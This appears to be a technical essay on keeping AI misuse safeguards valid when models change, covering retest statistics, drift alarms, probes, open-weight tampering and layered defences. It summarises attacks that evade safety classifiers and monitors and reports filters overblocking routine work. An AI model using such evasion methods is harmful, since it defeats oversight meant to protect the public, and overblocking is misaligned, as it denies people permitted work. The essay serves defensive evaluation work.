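| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | Expert judgement | Keep, and add requests for new abilities |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two set-ups | Check again if any safeguard changed |
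| The red team is more skilled than novice attackers | Hiring, pay and resources | Keep |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments about the model's goals and abilities | Argue again |
| The estimate of the time that bans cost an attacker is cautious | A separate test of the identity checks | Keep while the identity checks stay the same |
| The overall risk estimate is cautious | Expert judgement of a risk calculation | Calculate again |
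| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy | Keep, but check that a month is still short enough |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments | Keep |

The test of bans gives the clearest example of a result that carries over to a new model. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead of actually banning them. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Clymer and colleagues say the developer needs to run this second test only once for a given set of checks. The number of bans an attacker would incur depends on the classifiers and the new model, so the developer has to measure that again.

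The risk calculation shows why capability matters even if the safeguards are just as hard to evade as before. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Let p_pre(t) be the chance of success after time t with an unsafeguarded model, and p_post(t) the chance with a safeguarded one. The calculation assumes that

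p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Safeguards make answers take longer to get, but they don't lower the chance of success from a given number of answers. Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 50 answers for a 10% chance of success. That takes 10 days without safeguards. If safeguards add 0.8 days of jailbreaking per answer, it takes 10 + 40 = 50 days. Suppose a better model then gives the same chance after 25 answers. The safeguards still add 0.8 days per answer, but the total falls to 5 + 20 = 25 days, and more people will spend 25 days on an attempt than 50.

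The one-month limit needs a similar check. Clymer and colleagues ran an example simulation in which risk exceeded the developer's risk limit about three months after the release of a universal jailbreak. A more capable model could shorten that delay, possibly to less than a month. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests could cause serious harm.

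The way testers grade answers can also hide a loss of protection. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it gives at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives, so the threshold rises with the model's ability. If the old model without safeguards met 10 grading criteria, the threshold would be five, and an answer that got past the safeguards and met six would count. If the new model meets 16, the threshold rises to eight, and the same answer no longer counts. The developer could then report fewer failures even though attackers had obtained the same information. Scoring the new model against both thresholds would avoid this.

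The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. A developer can write a requirement such as preventing users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks before the new model exists, because it doesn't refer to any particular model. Most of the evidence, however, concerns a particular model. The institute recommends regular reassessment even for a system that hasn't changed, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

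### How many attacks a retest needs

If a safeguard misses a share p of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it misses none of n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 attacks, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a safeguard misses none of 300 test attacks, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a safeguard that misses 1% of attacks would stop all 300 only about 5% of the time. In general, no misses in n attacks puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 attacks without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

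Showing that a safeguard has got worse takes many more attacks than ruling out a very high miss rate. Suppose the miss rate rose from 1% to 2% when the model changed. The developer would need about 2,300 separate attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same attacks on both models may reduce that number, because attacks that fail against both provide little information about the change.

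These calculations apply to a fixed list of unrelated attacks, but people don't attack a model that way. If the 300 attacks are really 30 versions each of 10 strategies, and all versions of a strategy succeed or fail together, the developer has only 10 independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 26%. Attackers can also keep trying. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts against a safeguard with a 1% miss rate has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked.

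Attackers who learn from the safeguard's responses can also raise the miss rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports several attacks on a small text classifier. Standard jailbreak templates got past it 1% of the time. A language model that kept rewording a request, using the classifier's score as feedback, succeeded on one of 30 prompts. A program that used the classifier's weights to choose 20 extra tokens for each prompt succeeded on 47 of 100. Outsiders don't normally have a commercial classifier's weights, so the last figure overstates the risk for a hosted service. But testing only the templates would not have revealed this weakness.

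This is why Clymer and colleagues measure how long skilled people need to get harmful answers, rather than the share of attacks on a fixed list that get through. They let red-teamers spend months looking for jailbreaks, buy them, and try the easiest requests first. Their hypothetical developer trains on the red team's attacks only as part of the routine patching it also does in deployment. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping the red team but not other attackers.

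### Measuring false alarms on live traffic

Measuring a very low flag rate takes far more data. To measure a rate p to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p)

conversations. For the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged, n is about 770,000. The reason is that the precision depends on the number of flags, and it takes about 384 flags to get within 10%. A stored set of 100,000 conversations would produce only about 50, which gives a margin of 28% either way. The true requirement is probably higher still, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

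Few test sets are that large, and a stored set doesn't contain the new model's replies to its users. A silent trial solves both problems. The developer runs the safeguard on live traffic and records its scores but doesn't let it block anything, so a wrong threshold doesn't affect users. The developer can then use the saved scores to calculate how many conversations any other threshold would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure from such a trial, which they call a shadow deployment.

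The time this takes depends on the size of the service. A service with a million exchanges a day would collect enough data in less than a day, while one with 10,000 a day would need 11 weeks, which is longer than some models stay current. The smaller service could accept a margin of 30%, which needs about 85,000 exchanges, or a little over a week of data.

A safeguard also protects nobody during a silent trial, and a new model has no live traffic until some people can use it. An older text classifier could do the blocking while the new safeguard runs silently beside it, though this is an inference and not a procedure that Anthropic describes. The developer could also open the model to a small group first.

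The trial doesn't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many attacks were among the conversations that the safeguard left alone.

### Safeguards that change after release

Test results can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. The best public evidence comes from BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that SecureBio maintains. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand and that each went through three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts for general users, including prompts about how to get around DNA order screening. It should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including questions that only sound risky.

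SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of these prompts on models already in use.

| Model | Period | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | About 99%, almost unchanged | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% to about 80% | 97–99%, with a slight rise |
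| Gemini 3.1 Pro | An earlier pair of runs | 46% to 74% | Roughly steady |

The changes for Opus 5.5 and Grok are too large to be due to chance. Each change would be more than three standard errors even if the prompts in each pair of runs were separate random samples. Most other models stayed steady in October and November.

SecureBio could also tell roughly which layer had changed, because a refusal written by the model looks different from a block by the service around it. For Opus 5.5 and Grok, the change came from the number of blocks. Anthropic said in November that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives, which supports this explanation for Opus 5.5. Gemini's first run contained only refusals written by the model, while nearly all the refusals in its second run were blocks. SecureBio takes this as a sign of a new or stricter external layer.

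This makes launch figures a poor baseline for judging a replacement model. Opus 5.5's score from 29 October, for example, was out of date a week later. An operator should run the same prompts on the old and new models on the same day, and record blocks separately from refusals. BioTIER is also meant only to test direct questions, so a model could refuse every risky prompt in it and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak.

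### Automatic alarms for a drifting classifier

Between tests, an operator can watch for changes in the scores that a classifier gives to live traffic. Leong's alarm does this without labels, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a saved set from normal traffic. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 90% of the saved scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.3. The alarm goes off when the gap exceeds a limit set on harmless traffic.

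Leong tested the alarm in 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of altered traffic. Each run started with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 altered ones. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm went off after the switch and did not go off on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, it went off about 40 prompts after the switch on average. But most of the altered prompts were harmful, so the change was abrupt and far more obvious than it will be on most services.

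The alarm did much worse in three harder tests:

- **Attacks aimed at the monitored classifier.** Leong took 22 prompts that had successfully fooled one classifier and fed them to that classifier in 40 runs. The alarm missed them in 38, because an attack that fools the classifier gets the same low score as a harmless prompt.
- **A small share of altered prompts.** In a simulation, altered prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the alarm caught them 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations could detect a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. But its false alarms hardly changed on mixed traffic in one run and rose to 100% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two.
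- **Varied harmless traffic.** When Leong mixed in sources such as creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

The small-share test matters most for misuse. Anthropic's system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so attacks could become ten times as common and still make up far less than 4% of traffic. This kind of alarm is better suited to detecting a broad change in the scores, such as the halving in the earlier example, than a rise in attacks.

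Leong didn't test a model swap. If the classifier reads replies, a swap would probably set off the alarm even if nothing was wrong, because the saved scores come from the old model's replies. The operator should therefore save new scores after the swap, but it should first find out why the scores changed. Otherwise, it may accept a broken safeguard's scores as normal.

A second classifier can catch some attacks that the first one misses. Of 49 attack prompts that the target classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard 3 caught 37 by giving a very different score. The best of the other classifiers caught 46. In a related test, an attacker who could see the weights of both classifiers got 11 of 20 prompts past both, though some of the 20 had low scores to begin with. An operator can set up and test a second text classifier well before the model is replaced.

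Leong also describes a failure that could easily happen when an operator replaces the judge model in a cascade. A reasoning model uses tokens before it gives its verdict. If the operator has capped the output at a few tokens, the reply is empty, and the software may record a default score instead of an error. With a cap of 16 tokens, three reasoning models gave no valid verdicts in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to give valid verdicts on half of a set of harmless prompts, and 117 on half of a set of attacks. A cap that works in a quick test with harmless prompts could still fail on attacks. The operator could find the problem within minutes by counting valid verdicts.

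### The order of preparation

The order below is an inference from the evidence above, not a procedure that any developer has published.

| Stage | Work to do | What could make it outdated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new weights exist | Write requirements, collect test requests, hire the red team, test the identity checks, train text classifiers, practise the response to a jailbreak | New abilities that nobody expected |
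| With an early checkpoint | Run first capability tests, try out probe training, begin red-teaming, check the software | Later training |
| With the final model | Train the final probes, set thresholds, test refusals and over-refusal, red-team the whole system | Any later change to the model or its safeguards |
| With live traffic | Run the silent trial, save scores for the drift alarm, repeat the fixed tests, continue red-teaming | The next swap |

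Test requests can stay useful for months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, used the complete BioTIER release from 16 March to test a new model, Beam. A developer can prepare such a set for its own next model, as long as it keeps the prompts out of the training data. It is also worth practising the response early, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, because a team that has never tried to meet a one-month limit doesn't know whether it can.

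A developer can use an early checkpoint to find mistakes, such as software that reads the wrong layers, to choose a probe design, and to see whether the model has abilities that call for new test requests. It should set the probe's thresholds last, because further training can shift the probe's scores. A capability test on a checkpoint can show that a danger exists but can't rule one out, because later training may add abilities.

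Some evidence can remain valid after small changes to the final model if the tests allow for them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so its red team never attacks a fixed set of weights for long. They include the retraining in the test, with the developer retraining after every 24 hours or every three successful requests, whichever comes first. The results then describe a regularly patched system, and the next patch doesn't invalidate them. Red-teaming has to start again for a new generation of the model, which changes far more than a patch does.

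The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes testing safeguards separately and then combining the results, which lets a developer spread the work over these stages. But not all of the work can be done early. Outside testers got access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release. On that schedule, most of a red-teaming effort that lasts months has to happen while the public is already using the model. A developer that replaces its model every eight weeks would never finish a three-month test before the model was replaced. It could at least keep the same red team from one model to the next, so that the testers start each round with the attacks that nearly worked in the last.

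## Why build internal safeguards if external ones are easier to keep?

Developers build internal safeguards mainly because a probe adds almost no computation, and because refusal training is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model when somebody downloads it. But a hosted service can usually afford some external checks, and people can cheaply remove refusal training from downloaded weights. A third reason is that a probe can detect signals missing from the text, but the evidence for this is weaker, since in some tests a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well.

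### The case for putting most effort outside the model

Work on a text classifier or a vetting procedure mostly carries over to the next model, while improvements to refusal training stay in the old weights. The developer can also test and fix a classifier without retraining the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

A separate classifier and the model may also fail on different requests. Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to play a character who gives hacking advice. The trick depends on the chatbot continuing the story. The classifier only has to label the conversation, so the story may have less effect on it. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds that separate language models can recognise new categories of harm. But Young found that two guard models, which are themselves language models, sometimes answered harmful requests instead of judging them.

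Account controls depend less on the model because they act on a person rather than a message. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because it controls the service that runs the model.

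Kramár and colleagues say that current training methods don't make refusals robust enough, citing 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues on attacks. Their argument supports adding a second check, but it doesn't show that the check belongs outside the model, because they chose to monitor requests with a probe, which reads the model's activations. Anthropic and OpenAI use external safeguards when they rebuild classifiers and vet security teams, but both also use internal ones, training their models to refuse and running classifiers on activations.

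### What a cheap probe offers

Kramár and colleagues estimate that a separate monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of a request. Their probes were about as accurate as the larger Gemini classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a larger gap, about a millionfold, from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues. The ratio depends on the separate model and the probe, but it is large in any case. Since most requests are harmless, a service that checks every request with a language model spends most of its monitoring budget on harmless traffic.

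Oldfield and colleagues tried to get more accuracy out of activations without adding a second language model. A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, whatever the other activations are. Their classifier adds terms that multiply activations together, so one can change how much another counts. With z as the activations, the first two stages are

score₁ = b + w·z

score₂ = score₁ + zᵀWz

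where W holds a weight for each pair of activations. Later stages add products of three or more. The researchers train the stages in order and freeze each one before training the next, so the service can stop after any stage.

The check ends after the first stage if the score is decisive. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a score of 3 is decisive because σ(3) ≈ 0.95, but a score of 0.5 gives about 0.62, so the classifier computes the next stage. In tests on four models with up to 30 billion weights, this design matched or beat small neural network probes of the same size. On some models, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for certain kinds of harmful prompt.

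Every stage reads the guarded model's activations, so the developer has to retrain the whole classifier after a model swap. Retraining may not take many examples, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) claims in its title. But reusing the old settings can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the middle layer was the best place for a probe in three of the six models tested. In another, Qwen3.5, a probe there had an AUC 0.08 lower than one at the best layer.

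### Does a probe read more than the words?

A model that has processed "how do I kill a Python process" has probably computed that the question is about software. A probe can use that result, while a word counter registers only "kill". This is a good reason to expect probes to beat word counts, but not necessarily every text classifier, since a separate language model can also work out the meaning.

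Tsatsos compared his probes with several simple text classifiers trained on the same prompts. The best classifier counted sequences of three to five characters. He then tested the probes and the classifiers on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts sound harmful but come from different authors.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |
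| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The probes clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest, where spotting alarming words doesn't help much. On OR-Bench, their lead almost disappeared for Llama but stayed at 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were responding partly to how dangerous a prompt sounded.

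The threshold didn't carry over between datasets either, even when the model stayed the same. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench.

He also cites a less favourable result by Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts worked as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

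*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested a harder distinction, between harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. The researchers trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them to 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. With the threshold set on the broad data, the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

A probe can score the harmful request above its harmless partner in every such pair and still be hard to use. Suppose two harmful requests score 5 and 2, and their harmless partners score 4 and 1. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scores 4. If the requests in a pair differ mainly in who is asking and why, the information needed to tell them apart may be in the account records and not in the model.

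*Prompted to Discriminate* provides the best evidence that activations add something to the text itself. It added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify the request, and then read the activations. This consistently improved probes on datasets that weren't used to train them. Even a choice between "A" and "B" that didn't mention harm improved the ranking, and naming the real criterion helped further at low false positive rates. A classifier that only counts words would gain nothing from the same words after every prompt, so the improvement must come from how the model processes them. Because the instruction is only text, a developer could try it on the next model but would still have to train a new probe.

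None of these results shows that a probe can find evidence of misuse that a capable language model couldn't find by reading the same conversation. The guarded model's own analysis of a user's request is also computed from text. For misuse, then, a probe's firmest advantage is that it can use this analysis with very little extra computation. The argument that probes can detect signals that don't appear in the text is probably stronger for other risks, such as a model that gives deceptive answers.

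### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without its classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post about open-weight models and biological risk, concludes that a safeguard on such a model has to be in the weights.

This argument supports refusal training and data filtering but not probes, which somebody running the model can simply leave out.

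Even refusal training gives limited protection. Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation. In a RAND interview, she described a 2026 study in which her team found that several open-weight models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she thinks many capable actors could do it. She also cautions that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, and that researchers find it hard to test how much a model would help with the other steps.

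Researchers are trying to develop tamper-resistant training, which would make safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Guerra calls this the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will achieve it. Filtering the pretraining data has held up better than other methods in published tests, though only on small models.

OpenAI planned for the removal of safeguards when it released gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below its High level for biological risk. This is an inability case, meaning that it relies on the model's limited capabilities, so OpenAI would need a new one for a more capable successor.

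Few developers test open models this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, government testers found that the safeguards in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers compared its ability with that of closed American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the public versions of those models have the safeguards on. Comparing ability alone therefore leaves out a large difference in what an ordinary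 user can do.

Restricting open models would have drawbacks too. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in because safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its work as an attack.

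### How far layers fail together

RAND (2026) argues that no single safeguard can prevent AI-assisted biological attacks and proposes nine measures that work together, only some of which concern AI models. It expects different measures to stop different people. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, while a state programme is more likely to be deterred by the risk of getting caught.

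How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose an internal and an external safeguard each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% get past both (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

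Kramár and colleagues found that their probe missed 42.5% of attacks hidden in stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. A service that blocked anything either one flagged would miss about 8.8% of these attacks if the misses were independent. The separate error rates don't show how much the misses overlap, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20.7%.

Anthropic tested a probe together with a text classifier, and Leong tested a second text classifier. Their results suggest that different safeguards miss somewhat different attacks. But safeguards from one developer often share training data and rules, so if the rules omit a kind of attack, the probe and the classifier may both miss it.

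Attackers can also create overlap in what the layers miss by keeping only the prompts that get past all of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite the view that doing so may be impossible. Of the 16 classifiers they compared, only one missed fewer than 2% of known jailbreaks, and it flagged 44% of harmless very long prompts. An attacker they built to revise its prompts using feedback did little better than a model that wrote one story per attack, perhaps because single attempts already succeeded so often.

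Leong's attacks on text classifiers worked far better when the attacker had the classifier's weights, which is a reason to keep a classifier on the developer's own servers.

Account controls limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and the developer bans an account after five failures. The chance of success with one account is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so an attacker would need about 20 accounts on average. This limit helps if accounts are hard to get, but an attacker who perfects a prompt on a downloaded model may need only one attempt on the hosted service.

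Each added layer can also block more legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on biosecurity tasks. The models failed to detect many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine work. The providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the models. A developer that tests only the filter and model together could miss a serious weakness in its new model's refusals until somebody gets past the filter.

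### Hosting, turnover and cost

The choice of safeguards depends first on who runs the model. A developer that hosts its own model can use every kind of safeguard, as can an operator that hosts an open-weight model for customers. A company that rents a closed model can add only external ones. A developer that publishes weights has to judge whether the model would be acceptable without its refusal training.

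Frequent model changes favour external safeguards, but their advantage over probes is smaller than their advantage over refusal training. Retraining a probe takes little work, so most of the recurring work is setting the threshold and testing the whole system, and a text classifier needs much of that testing too. If a new probe takes one engineer a week and the model changes every eight weeks, probes take up an eighth of that engineer's time.

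Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on traffic. By Anthropic's figures, a probe could reduce the extra computation for safeguards from about 8% of the cost of serving the model to about 1%. Over eight weeks, the saving equals about four days of running the entire service (0.07 × 56 days). For a company with millions of users, that is worth far more than a week of an engineer's time. For a small service it may be worth less, and the operator could reasonably run a text classifier on every request instead of building a probe.
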